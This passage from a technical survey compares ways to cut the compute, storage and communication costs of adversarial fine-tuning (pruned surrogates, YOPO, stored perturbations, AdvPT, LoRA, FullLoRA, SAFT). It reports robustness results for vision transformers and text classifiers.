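These results come from at most 100 texts per setting and from GCG attacks of only ten rounds. He and colleagues note that stronger attacks designed with knowledge of the module's position have not yet been tested.

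### Attacking a pruned copy

A surrogate is a network that needs less compute than the full network and replaces it when computing the attack's perturbation. The full network then runs only for the update, using the finished perturbation. For this to work, the surrogate's gradients have to point in roughly the same direction as the full network's.

He and colleagues build their surrogate by removing neurons from the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. They run the fine-tuned classifier on a small set of clean texts and score each neuron by the size of its activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. A neuron scores highly if it is active and changing it would change the loss. They keep the highest-scoring neurons across all layers.

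On IMDB with Pythia, the full defended network gave these results:

| Neurons removed from the surrogate | GCG success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 75% | 95% |
| 25%, chosen at random | 95% |

Removing a quarter of the neurons reduced the operations per training step to 80.4% of the original. With half removed, the defended network was nearly as vulnerable as the undefended one, which GCG fooled 97% of the time. Removing neurons at random was just as bad, even at 25%. Clean accuracy does not reveal this failure, since it stayed between 94% and 97% for all three surrogates with up to half the neurons removed.

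The difference between 26% and 33% is about seven texts, which could be chance. On EnronSpam, pruning 25% lowered GCG success from 26% to 8%, but pruning 50% raised it to 76%. Finding a safe amount of pruning therefore requires testing on each new task, with a training run for every setting.

Pruning reduces computation by a smaller percentage than the share of feed-forward neurons it removes. If feed-forward layers hold a fraction f of the parameters and pruning removes a fraction r of their neurons, an attack step takes about 1 − fr of the original operations. With f = 0.75 and r = 0.25, this saves 19% of the operations in each attack step, but none in the update. For the settings in the main comparison, He and colleagues' formulas put the whole training step on Pythia at 0.85 of the unpruned version, slightly above the reported 0.804.

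A frozen backbone suits this method. He and colleagues choose the neurons once and copy the current module into the surrogate at every training step, so the surrogate differs from the full network only by the missing neurons. With full fine-tuning, the surrogate's weights would become outdated after every update, and the program would periodically have to copy them again and perhaps choose new neurons.

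In *Fast Propagation is Better*, Jia and colleagues draw a new surrogate for every batch instead of choosing a single one. They randomly skip some of the network's repeated blocks, then run both the single-step attack and the update on the remaining network, which shortens both. Training took 70% as long as random-start FGSM. The final model is the full network.

Jia and colleagues trained all the weights of the selected blocks, so the network could learn to work with blocks missing. A frozen backbone cannot adapt this way, though the small modules may correct for some of the missing blocks. Random skipping may therefore do more damage to a frozen backbone, as random pruning did in the work of He and colleagues.

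### Confining most attack steps to the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, cut the cost of an attack step by splitting the network after its first layer. Their method, YOPO, has two settings, m and n. For each batch, it repeats the following m times:

1. Run one full forward and backward pass, and save p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output.
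2. Hold p constant and improve the perturbation n times. Each time, multiply p by the current Jacobian of the first layer to get an approximate input gradient.

YOPO-m-n makes m full passes through the network and changes the perturbation n times for each one, so YOPO-5-3 changes the perturbation 15 times with only five full passes. It adds up the weight gradients from the full passes and updates the weights once at the end. Free training is nearly the same as YOPO with n = 1, except that it updates the weights after every pass.

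Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet-34, a convolutional network, training all the weights from scratch.

| | Minutes | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-5 | 1,574 | 89.65% | 43.85% |
| PGD-10 | 2,713 | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Free training, m = 8 | 667 | 86.29% | 47.00% |
| YOPO-3-5 | 299 | 87.27% | 43.04% |
| YOPO-5-3 | 476 | 86.70% | 47.98% |

YOPO-5-3 matched PGD-10 and trained 5.7 times as fast, but using less computation per attack step explains only part of that speedup. The researchers report that an epoch of YOPO-5-3 takes about as much computation as an epoch of PGD-5. The PGD-5 run nevertheless took 3.3 times as long as the YOPO-5-3 run, so YOPO-5-3 must have trained for far fewer epochs. The remaining factor of 1.7 comes from using less computation per epoch. Fine-tuning for a fixed number of epochs should therefore give a speedup closer to 1.7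 than to 5.7.

The approximation gets worse as the perturbation moves away from the point where YOPO computed p, because the upper layers respond differently to the new perturbation. Consistent with this, YOPO-3-5 and YOPO-5-3 both change the perturbation 15 times, but the version with fewer full passes was 5 points less robust. Jia and colleagues also criticize YOPO for producing weak attacks. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) analyzes convergence by treating the frozen gradient as an inexact version of the true one.

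In a standard Vision Transformer, YOPO has a more basic problem. The first layer is the patch embedding, which is linear, so its Jacobian E is the same for every image. With p fixed, the approximate gradient Eᵀp is then identical in all n steps:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(E^\top p)\big), \quad n \text{ times}$$

Every step moves each pixel in the same direction, so the n steps are equivalent to one step of size nα and provide no new information about the loss. The same is true of any linear first layer, including a convolution with no nonlinearity after it, and of attacks on a language model's embeddings if the split comes right after the embeddings.

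YOPO would help on ViT-B only if it split the network after the first Transformer block or later. Each inner step would then take about a twelfth of the compute of F + G. The method would still be an approximation, and none of the experiments above test it.

Freezing the backbone helps YOPO in one respect, by removing most of the weight-gradient computation from every full pass. Training all weights takes m(F + G + W) of compute plus the inner steps, and training only small modules at every depth reduces the first term to about m(F + G). As in free training, this saves nearly a third for any m, but LoRA can't use the merging shortcut. The trainable parameters stay fixed until the batch is finished, so updating them can't make p stale.

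### Keeping perturbations from earlier epochs

A program can store each image's perturbation and start the next epoch's attack from it instead of from random noise. If the weights have changed little, the stored perturbation is already close to a good one, so one or two new steps may be as effective as several from random noise. Jia and colleagues mention an earlier method of theirs that starts from prior perturbations, and note that it requires more storage.

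At one byte per pixel value, the perturbations for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take up 154 MB. For ImageNet at 224×224 pixels, they take up about 193 GB, and the program has to read and write them every epoch. It also has to crop and flip each perturbation the same way as its image so that they stay aligned.

A stored perturbation is a safe starting point for an attack because the new attack steps use the current network's gradients. Without new steps, the perturbation goes out of date, even when only the head is trainable. Small updates slow this but don't prevent it. Neddo and colleagues' LoRA training has this weakness because it uses images attacked only once, in advance.

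R2D2 reuses attack results when repeating the attack would take too much compute. In He and colleagues' version, each round attacks 200 texts with the current model and adds the results to a pool. The model then trains for 200 steps on a mix of 80% adversarial and 20% clean texts. The program picks recent and high-loss examples more often, so suffixes that have stopped working gradually fall out of use. Even with this reuse, R2D2 took 5 to 22 times as many operations as LAT.

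### Storing adversarial features of a frozen encoder

Storing features saves far more computation than storing perturbations because the backbone no longer has to run. This is impossible with an ordinary adversarial attack, since the perturbation depends on the trainable head. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by changing the attack.

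Their method, AdvPT, works on CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of texts such as "a photo of a cat". AdvPT freezes both of CLIP's encoders and trains 32 vectors that replace the fixed words of the prompt. It proceeds in two stages:

1. Attack every training image once with PGD-10 at ε = 8, run the image encoder on the result and store the embedding.
2. Discard the image encoder. Train the prompt vectors so that the text embedding of the correct class matches the stored image embedding.

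The first-stage attack does not use the text. It perturbs an image to move its embedding as far as possible from the clean one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The attack depends only on the frozen image encoder, so the stored embeddings remain correct for it even as the prompt changes.

On most datasets, Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained for 100 epochs. Repeating the attack in every epoch would take 10(F + G) + F per image each time, or 2,100 units per image over the whole run. Computing the embeddings once takes about 22 units per image, including the clean forward pass. Each update in the second stage still has to run the text encoder forward and backward for one prompt per class, or 1,000 prompts on ImageNet. Storing the embeddings of all the ImageNet training images takes only about 2.6 GB at 512 numbers each.

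On Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, AdvPT took at most a tenth as long as adversarial training with PGD-10. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also report a figure of more than 100, but they seem to have multiplied the time saving by the performance gain, so this figure isn't a speedup.

Their robustness results rest on a limited threat model. The attacker knows all the weights of both encoders but doesn't know about the prompt tuning. Under a 40-step version of the same embedding attack, with a test budget of ε = 16, AdvPT improved CLIP ViT-B/16 as follows:

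| | Flowers | Pets | Food101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, clean | 71.4% | 89.1% | 86.1% | 66.1% |
| Ordinary prompts, attacked | 6.4% | 24.4% | 14.0% | 6.6% |
| AdvPT, clean | 87.6% | 91.3% | 84.4% | 69.1% |
| AdvPT, attacked | 37.4% | 41.9% | 38.8% | 19.9% |

The gains were smaller under AutoAttack, which targets the match between image and text, and AdvPT's accuracy stayed below 30% on every dataset. An attacker with the trained prompts could optimize against them directly and would probably lower accuracy further. These results therefore aren't comparable with the robust accuracies of ordinary adversarial training, where the attacker knows every parameter.

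The same idea could apply to linear probing on any frozen backbone. The head would be trained on features from an attack computed without it. This would leave the same gap, because the head would learn to tolerate one fixed displacement of each image's features, while an attacker who knows the head could choose another.

### Choosing a method

Some of these methods can be combined. For example, token dropping reduces the compute needed for YOPO's full passes, and a pruned surrogate can be used to attack a hidden layer, as in LAT-ReFT. The methods' errors also combine, so it makes sense to add one method at a time. Whatever the training attack leaves out, the final test should attack the full network's real input and use the trained parameters.

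| Method | Assumes | Saves | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token dropping (AGAT) | Every token attends to every other | About 42% of the operations in every pass on ViT-B | 5 to 7 points of AutoAttack accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' runs |
| Hidden-layer attack (LAT, LAT-ReFT) | Real attacks cause similar changes at that layer | The attack's backward pass below the layer, and its forward pass if the program stores the hidden states | Input changes that the hidden perturbations don't resemble, as on PasswordMatch |
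| Pruned surrogate | The pruned network has similar gradients | About a fifth of each attack step with 25% of the neurons removed | Nearly total loss of robustness with 50% removed |
| Random subnetworks | The network can learn to work with blocks missing | About 30% of the time of random-start FGSM | No evidence for frozen backbones |
| First-layer steps (YOPO) | The part below the split is nonlinear, and p changes slowly | Most full passes of a long attack | Weaker attacks, and no benefit from the inner steps after a linear layer |
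| Stored perturbations | The weights change slowly between epochs | Some attack steps | Outdated attacks if the program takes no new steps |
| Stored adversarial features (AdvPT) | The encoder is completely frozen, and the attack ignores the trained part | All image-encoder passes after the first epoch | An attacker who knows the trained part |

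## Storing and serving many robust variants

Disk space, unlike training time, falls roughly in proportion to the number of trainable parameters. The number of attack steps doesn't affect it, because nothing from the attack has to be stored with the finished model. Full fine-tuning produces a complete new set of weights for every robust variant of a network, whereas variants made with parameter-efficient updates share one frozen backbone and each add only a small file.

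### Fifty variants of one backbone

Stored as 32-bit numbers, a full copy of ViT-B takes 341 MB. The rank-32 FullLoRA module of Yuan and colleagues has 4.85 million parameters and takes 19.4 MB. Fifty variants, covering ten datasets at five perturbation budgets each, would take 17 GB as full copies but only 1.3 GB as one backbone with 50 modules, a 13-fold reduction.

For V variants whose modules are each a fraction p of the backbone's size, storage shrinks by a factor of

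$$\frac{V}{1+pV}$$

With many variants, the storage saving approaches a factor of 1/p, or about 18 for FullLoRA. A single variant saves no storage, since the backbone and its module together take 360 MB.

Sharing a backbone reduces storage by a larger factor for language models, because their modules are usually smaller relative to the backbone. In 16-bit numbers, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB, and a LoRA module with 40 million parameters takes 80 MB. Fifty variants take 800 GB as full copies and 20 GB with a shared backbone. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut a checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB by applying rank-4 LoRA to two attention matrices per layer. They calculate that 100 adapted models would take about 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

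Lowering the rank saves a lot of storage but little training time. At rank 8, a FullLoRA module takes 5.1 MB, and the 50 variants of ViT-B take 0.6 GB. Training time fell only from 8.38 to 7.87 hours on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.94% to 45.10%.

Each file must include everything that differs from the backbone. The classification head adds 31 KB for ten classes and 3.1 MB for 1,000. Networks with batch normalization also keep running averages of their activations, which can change during training even when all the weights are frozen. The modules work only with the exact backbone they were trained on, so replacing it means retraining all 50.

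In *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (2024), Lv, Cao and colleagues tried to make storage grow more slowly than the number of modules by training a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. It takes learned vectors representing an adversarial training method, a layer and a position within the layer, and outputs the matching LoRA matrices. For ViT-B at rank 16, the hypernetwork has 18.26 million parameters and takes 73 MB.

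Whether a shared hypernetwork saves space depends on the size of the modules it replaces. Yuan and colleagues' rank-16 FullLoRA has 2.46 million parameters, so the hypernetwork saves space only if it replaces at least eight such modules. Lv and colleagues list 9.40 million for FullLoRA at the same rank, which would lower the break-even point to two. They write that one hypernetwork could generate hundreds or thousands of modules, but they tested at most five training methods, all on the same dataset, and merged the results into one model. Adding a variant later would also require retraining the hypernetwork, which could change the existing variants.

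### What a sparse update has to store

A sparse update must store the positions of the changed weights as well as their new values. SAFT, the sparse method of Wang and colleagues, changes 3.1 million weights of ViT-B. The values take 12.4 MB, and their 32-bit positions take another 12.4 MB. The file is therefore 28% larger than a FullLoRA module, although SAFT trains 36% fewer parameters.

*Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (Sung, Nair and Raffel, 2021) points out that if values and positions each take 32 bits, a sparse file is smaller than a full copy only when fewer than half the weights change. If 10% change, the file is a fifth of the full size. *Step-by-Step Unmasking for Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a larger format, with up to two 32-bit indices and a 64-bit value per changed weight, which would bring SAFT's file to about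 50 MB.

Better encodings store the positions of the changed weights in much less space. A mask with one bit for every weight in the backbone takes 10.7 MB. Storing the distance from each changed weight to the next takes about 3.1 MB, because the distances average about 27 positions and nearly all of them fit in one byte.

| ViT-B, 32-bit values | One variant | Backbone and 50 variants |
|---|---|---|
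| Full copies | 341 MB | 17.0 GB (no shared backbone) |
| SAFT, 32-bit positions | 24.8 MB | 1.6 GB |
| SAFT, one-bit mask | 23.1 MB | 1.5 GB |
| FullLoRA, rank 32 | 19.4 MB | 1.3 GB |
| SAFT, one-byte distances | 15.5 MB | 1.1 GB |
| Bias terms | 0.4 MB | 0.36 GB |
| Classification head, ten classes | 0.03 MB | 0.34 GB |

If all variants change the same weights, they can share one list of positions. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning without Introducing New Latency* (2023) proposes a universal mask that selects the pretrained weights with the smallest magnitudes. A program could recompute this mask from the backbone instead of storing the positions.

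The choice of weights seems to matter too much in adversarial training for an arbitrary mask to work. When Wang and colleagues trained the 5% of weights with the largest magnitudes, accuracy under PGD-20 was 22.18%, compared with 44.41% for the weights SAFT selected. They didn't test the smallest weights. Selections made with four different attacks on CIFAR-10 overlapped by 83% to 92%, so variants that differ only in the training attack could probably share a mask. There is less reason to expect that variants trained on different datasets could share one.

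A simpler way to shrink the file is to select fewer weights. Cutting SAFT's selection from 5% to 1% of weights lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.8 points, and it should reduce the file to about a fifth of its size.

For SAFT, an ordinary save command writes 341 MB per variant instead of any of these small files, because the changed weights sit inside the backbone's full matrices. To produce a small file, the program has to compare those matrices with the originals and extract the differences.

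### Checkpoints during training

A checkpoint for resuming training also contains the optimizer state. For ViT-B with momentum, each checkpoint takes 681 MB with full fine-tuning and 39 MB with FullLoRA. A run with single-step attacks should save one after every epoch, which over 40 epochs takes 27 GB with full fine-tuning and 1.6 GB with FullLoRA. For the 8-billion-parameter model with Adam in mixed precision, one checkpoint takes 112 GB with full fine-tuning and about 0.6 GB with LoRA. Writing the 112 GB checkpoint at 1 GB per second takes almost two minutes.

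Sung and colleagues used sparse updates to shrink checkpoints even when training a ResNet-34 from scratch, without adversarial examples. They updated a newly chosen 10% of the weights in each epoch. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.9%, the same as in ordinary training. But each checkpoint records only one epoch's changes, so restoring the network at epoch 30 also requires the earlier checkpoints.

### Exchanging gradients between GPUs

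In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a copy of the network and processes its own share of the batch. The GPUs then exchange and average their gradients so all copies make the same update. *The Big Send-off* (2025) puts this exchange at 4 GB per update for a model with a billion trainable parameters in 32-bit precision. Freezing the backbone removes its gradients from the exchange.

With the usual ring method, R GPUs that average M bytes of gradients each send

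$$\frac{2(R-1)}{R}\,M$$

bytes. For ViT-B on four GPUs, that is 511 MB with full fine-tuning and 29 MB with FullLoRA. The connection between the GPUs determines whether anyone notices the difference.

| Connection speed | Full fine-tuning | FullLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 500 GB/s (fast links within a server) | 1 ms | 0.06 ms |
| 10 GB/s | 51 ms | 3 ms |
| 1.25 GB/s (10-gigabit Ethernet) | 409 ms | 23 ms |

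A full fine-tuning step took Wang and colleagues 1,118 ms on one GPU. With four GPUs each working at that speed, the gradient exchange would add at most 0.1%, 5% or 37%, depending on the connection. PyTorch also splits the exchange into pieces and starts sending them during the backward pass, so some or all of the exchange adds no time to the step. *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026) describes a geophysics model whose 800 MB exchange took about a millisecond on fast links and added essentially no time.

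Attack steps need no exchange between GPUs, because each GPU attacks its own images with its own copy of the network. The added attack time makes the exchange a smaller share of the total, as it does with the weight gradients. An exchange that adds 30% to a step of ordinary full fine-tuning adds 18% with FGSM and 5% with PGD-7. But the next attack can't start until the exchange is finished, because it needs the updated weights. On a slow network, FullLoRA therefore saves the same number of seconds per update with or without an attack.

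Yuan and colleagues' timings show no extra saving from exchanging less data between GPUs. LoRA took 28% less time than full fine-tuning on Imagenette with one GPU, and 27% less on ImageNet with four GPUs and images of the same size. Their attack loop probably inflated both full fine-tuning times, but if the exchange were slow, the saving should still have been larger on four GPUs.

Some training code exchanges more gradients between GPUs than it needs to. With PyTorch's standard data-parallel wrapper, a plain `backward()` in the attack loop averages the parameter gradients across GPUs at every attack step. Running the attack on the unwrapped network (`model.module`) avoids this. SAFT saves no communication if the program masks the gradients only after the exchange, because the GPUs have already sent all 341 MB.

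Models too large for one GPU can be trained with ZeRO-3, a widely used method from the DeepSpeed library. Each GPU stores only part of every layer and collects the rest when it needs that layer. This normally happens once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, so attack steps also cause traffic between GPUs. With PGD-7, the GPUs collect the whole backbone 16 times per training step. Full fine-tuning adds one transfer of similar size for the gradients. Freezing the backbone removes only that transfer, which saves one in 17, or 5.9%, the same share as for compute.

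LoRA's main advantage here is that it may avoid the need to split the model across GPUs. The 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer state with full fine-tuning, but 17 GB with LoRA. If the activations also fit, each GPU can hold the whole backbone, and the GPUs exchange only the LoRA gradients.

ZeRO-3 also conflicts with switching `requires_grad` on and off between steps, which is one way to speed up the attack. *Semantic Flow Regularization* (2026) reports that this made runs hang without an error message. The problem mainly affects full fine-tuning, because a frozen backbone's flags are already off.

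### Merging for deployment

Plain LoRA adds no inference overhead once it is merged into the backbone. Neither do sparse and bias updates, which only change existing weights. Ordinary adapters can't be merged because they are nonlinear and because, as *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) points out, they run in series with the original matrix, whereas LoRA runs in parallel.

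Adapters slow inference most when batches are small and texts are short. Hu and colleagues timed a forward pass of GPT-2 medium with two types of adapter. Adapters added 2% to 3% to the time for a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens, but 21% to 30% for a single text of 128 tokens, because the GPU has to run the adapters' small operations one after another. Prompts also slow inference, because their extra tokens remain after training.

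FullLoRA's modules can't be merged into the base weights either, because of their normalization. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, training with FullLoRA took 13% longer than training only the patch embedding, which adds nothing to the network. That figure includes the time spent computing the modules' gradients, so it's only a rough guide to the overhead at inference.

Merged variants can't share a backbone in GPU memory, but they can still share one on disk if the server stores 50 small modules and builds each merged network when it loads. For rank-32 LoRA on ViT-B, computing BA takes about 2.5 billion multiplications, less than half the number needed to classify one CIFAR-10 image. All 50 merged ViT-B networks take 17 GB, which fits on a 24 GB GPU. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 50 merged copies would take 800 GB.

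The alternative is to keep the LoRA modules separate from the backbone. The server runs the backbone's matrix products once for a mixed batch of requests, then adds each request's own LoRA output. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes this as the approach of recent serving systems. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared it with merged copies of Llama-7B on an 80 GB A100.

| Variants of Llama-7B | Separate modules, requests per second | Merged copies, requests per second |
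|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 7.99 | out of memory |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | out of memory |

Sheng and colleagues also tried keeping one backbone in memory and merging a different module into it as requests came in. This was faster than separate modules when there was only one variant, but slower with more than two, because the GPU sat partly idle during each switch. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public service that ran 25 variants of Mistral-7B on a single A100 with separate modules. These were ordinary language models, but adversarial training wouldn't change the memory or compute needed to serve them.

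Sparse updates are quicker to switch. In *Sparse High Rank Adapters*, Bhardwaj, Pandey and colleagues (2024) changed 1% to 2% of a model's weights and stored the new values with their positions. Loading such an update on a CPU was 5 to 16 times faster than merging LoRA, because the program overwrites a few weights instead of changing whole matrices. They developed the method for phones, which have too little memory for several copies of a model and can run inference up to 30% slower with unmerged LoRA. The method would suit SAFT too, but the network can hold only one variant at a time, so requests for different variants can't share a batch.

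### When storage decides the choice

Parameter-efficient methods save no storage when only one robust model is needed. Merged LoRA, SAFT and full fine-tuning all produce a 341 MB network, and FullLoRA produces a slightly larger one.

Saving storage is a weak reason to use parameter-efficient updates, even for 50 variants of ViT-B. A shared backbone saves about 16 GB of disk space, while training the variants with PGD-10 at Yuan and colleagues' speeds would take about 400 GPU-hours with either FullLoRA or an efficient version of full fine-tuning. The choice should depend on robustness and training time, unless the variants must be sent to many devices over a slow connection, where sending 19 MB per variant instead of 341 MB makes a difference.

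With large language models, storage can be reason enough to choose LoRA modules over full copies. An 80 GB GPU can hold four full copies of the 8-billion-parameter model with some room left for activations, so keeping 50 variants ready would take 13 GPUs. The backbone and all 50 LoRA modules take 20 GB and fit on one. If most variants receive few requests, the other 12 GPUs would be mostly idle, and the provider would pay for them as long as the service runs. A provider with a separate variant for each of thousands of customers could hardly use full copies.

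## Comparing robustness at equal cost

A training run that uses less compute or memory is an improvement only if no other run with the same budget gives a better network. We can check this by fixing the budget, either in GPU-hours (hours multiplied by the number of GPUs) or in peak memory. We then configure each method to make the best use of that budget and compare the clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy of the resulting networks.

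*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that a convolutional network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute as the previous record holder on CIFAR-10, scored 1 point higher than it under AutoAttack. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters, which was too many for its training compute.

Compute is a reasonable substitute for GPU-hours if it is counted correctly. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) adds up the forward and backward passes for training and for the adversarial search, and counts every backward pass as 4ND operations, which includes computing weight gradients. An attack that computes only input gradients needs 2ND per backward pass, so this method would overstate the compute used by its search by up to half.

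The percentage of trainable parameters is not a cost at all. Yuan and colleagues varied the rank of FullLoRA on ViT-B and CIFAR-10:

| Rank | Trainable parameters | Hours | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27 million | 7.87 | 84.52% | 45.10% |
| 16 | 2.46 million | 8.01 | 85.93% | 45.82% |
| 32 | 4.85 million | 8.38 | 87.12% | 46.94% |
| 64 | 9.62 million | 8.72 | 86.82% | 47.12% |

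Increasing the rank from 8 to 64 raised the parameter count 7.6-fold and the training time by 11%. Going from rank 8 to 32 added half an hour of training and improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.8 points, which is worth the extra time. Going from 32 to 64 added 0.2 points, not much more than the variation between repeated runs (a standard deviation of 0.09 at rank 32).

The percentage of weights trained doesn't reliably predict accuracy either. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, fine-tuned four vision networks without adversarial examples, on training sets with some wrong labels. For three of the networks, rank-one LoRA had a lower test loss than full training of the same layers, though it trained less than 1% as many weights.

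### What LoRA and FullLoRA give up

Each cell in the next table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, for ViT-B in Yuan and colleagues' runs. All the networks started from ordinary ImageNet pretraining. The FullLoRA figures are averages of five runs, except on ImageNet.

| Clean / AutoAttack | All weights | LoRA | FullLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.83 / 48.26 | 84.11 / 45.13 | 87.16 / 46.97 |
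| CIFAR-100 | 61.02 / 27.49 | 63.91 / 22.53 | 61.23 / 25.80 |
| TinyImageNet | 44.79 / 22.07 | 45.12 / 18.42 | 45.25 / 20.80 |
| Imagenette | 93.40 / 67.60 | 94.00 / 60.00 | 93.48 / 64.02 |
| ImageNet | 73.82 / 47.39 | 73.84 / 42.32 | 73.98 / 45.17 |

The ImageNet row is the easiest to interpret because the three clean accuracies are almost the same. LoRA lost 5.1 points of robustness there, and FullLoRA lost 2.2. On CIFAR-10, FullLoRA lost 1.3 points under AutoAttack but gained 4.3 on clean images, a tradeoff some users would accept. The Imagenette gaps are less certain because the test set has only 500 images.

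With an efficient attack loop, full fine-tuning would have taken about 7.8 hours on CIFAR-10, roughly the same as either LoRA method. At equal GPU-hours, LoRA was therefore 3 points less robust than full fine-tuning.

The comparison should include smaller or faster backbones, since they also save time. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Swin-B in 6.44 hours and reached 46.57% accuracy under AutoAttack. LoRA on ViT-B took 8.10 hours and reached 45.13%. The Swin-B time is probably also inflated, which would make the real time difference larger. Clean accuracy was 2.8 points lower on Swin-B.

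### How SAFT chooses its weights

SAFT, the sparse method of Wang and colleagues, starts with one epoch of adversarial training in which it gives each weight θᵢ a score:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|\,\right]$$

A high score means that the loss on adversarial images is sensitive to that weight. The program selects the highest-scoring 5% of weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices and trains them from their pretrained values for 40 epochs while everything else stays fixed.

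The argument for the method is that these gradients are very unevenly distributed across weights. The top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient magnitude in ViT-B on CIFAR-10, and 43.2% in a ResNet-50.

Wang and colleagues also trained 5% of the weights chosen in other ways:

| Selection | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.32% | 11.92% |
| Largest weights | 38.32% | 22.18% |
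| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.33% | 25.36% |
| Largest gradients on adversarial images (SAFT) | 82.55% | 44.41% |

The gaps are huge, but the selections differ both in which weights are trained and in how far those weights move. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. A random 5% of the weights should account for about 5% of the gradient, so at the same learning rate they move about a thirteenth as far in total as SAFT's selection. Wang and colleagues used one schedule for all four selections, so part of SAFT's advantage may be that only its weights had a suitable learning rate.

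In another experiment, zeroing the highest-scoring 5% of weights in the fully fine-tuned network reduced PGD-20 accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it to 39.48%. Zeroing the highest-scoring weights also reduced clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so these weights matter to the network in general, not only to its robustness.

The selection also becomes outdated during training. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the scores during SAFT training, the new top 5% shared 95.65% of its weights with the original selection after one epoch, 55.73% after ten, and 57.58% at the end. That is far more than the roughly 5% that two random selections would share, but it means more than 40% of the weights that SAFT trains would no longer be selected.

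The SAFT paper didn't test reselecting which weights to update during training. This would take little extra compute, since SAFT already calculates every weight gradient, but it would require keeping the running totals in memory.

### SAFT against full fine-tuning

| Clean / AutoAttack | All weights | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04 / 41.16 | 79.51 / 38.63 | 82.55 / 41.61 |
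| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.14 / 22.58 | 60.78 / 19.76 | 62.60 / 21.80 |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 58.82 / 14.92 | 55.53 / 4.89 | 54.40 / 14.34 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09 / 40.53 | 75.57 / 34.97 | 78.13 / 38.47 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.00 / 35.92 | 67.29 / 29.85 | 67.37 / 33.20 |

SAFT beat full fine-tuning under AutoAttack in one of the five settings, by 0.45 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that training fewer weights reduces overfitting. That may be true, but the lead could also be chance, because they report only one figure per method and each has a sampling error of about half a point with 10,000 test images. They describe SAFT's remaining gap on ViT-S and Swin-B as about 1%, but under AutoAttack it was 2.1 and 2.7 points, and SAFT's clean accuracy was nearly 5 points lower on both.

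The differences in robustness between methods also depend on the training loss. With TRADES, a loss that balances clean and adversarial errors, all three methods had clean accuracies between 86% and 87%, so their robustness is directly comparable. Full fine-tuning scored 41.38% under AutoAttack, SAFT 41.04% and LoRA 38.00%. With MART, full fine-tuning scored 4.2 points higher than SAFT.

SAFT looks better on images that differ from the training data. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same ten classes, PGD-20 accuracy was 28.20% for SAFT, 27.10% for LoRA and 25.05% for full fine-tuning. The shift reversed the order of LoRA and full fine-tuning, so a comparison should include shifted images if they are expected in use.

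At equal cost, SAFT roughly ties with full fine-tuning on ViT-B. It takes the same time per step and about 1 GiB less memory, but its clean accuracy is slightly lower. LoRA did worst in these runs. It took 46% longer than full fine-tuning. If its modules had run as fast as their arithmetic allows, it would have taken about the same time but still been 2.5 points less robust.

### Three baselines for the same task

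Fully fine-tuned ViT-B scored 48.26% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in one paper and 41.16% in the other. This 7-point difference is more than twice the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA in either paper. Lv and colleagues provide a third set of baselines.

| ViT-B on CIFAR-10 | Yuan and colleagues | Lv and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training attack | PGD-10 | PGD-10 | PGD, steps not stated |
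| Batch size | not stated | 256 | 128 (from the timings) |
| Learning rate, all weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, LoRA | 5 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| LoRA rank | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| Learning rate drops at epochs | 35 and 38 | 28 and 36 | 35 and 38 |
| Clean accuracy without adversarial training | 98.65% | 97.52% | 96.26% |
| All weights, clean / AutoAttack | 82.83 / 48.26 | 87.22 / 48.55 | 85.04 / 41.16 |
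| LoRA, clean / AutoAttack | 84.11 / 45.13 | 87.87 / 47.25 | 79.51 / 38.63 |
| FullLoRA, clean / AutoAttack | 87.16 / 46.97 | 87.62 / 47.14 | 79.59 / 39.07 |

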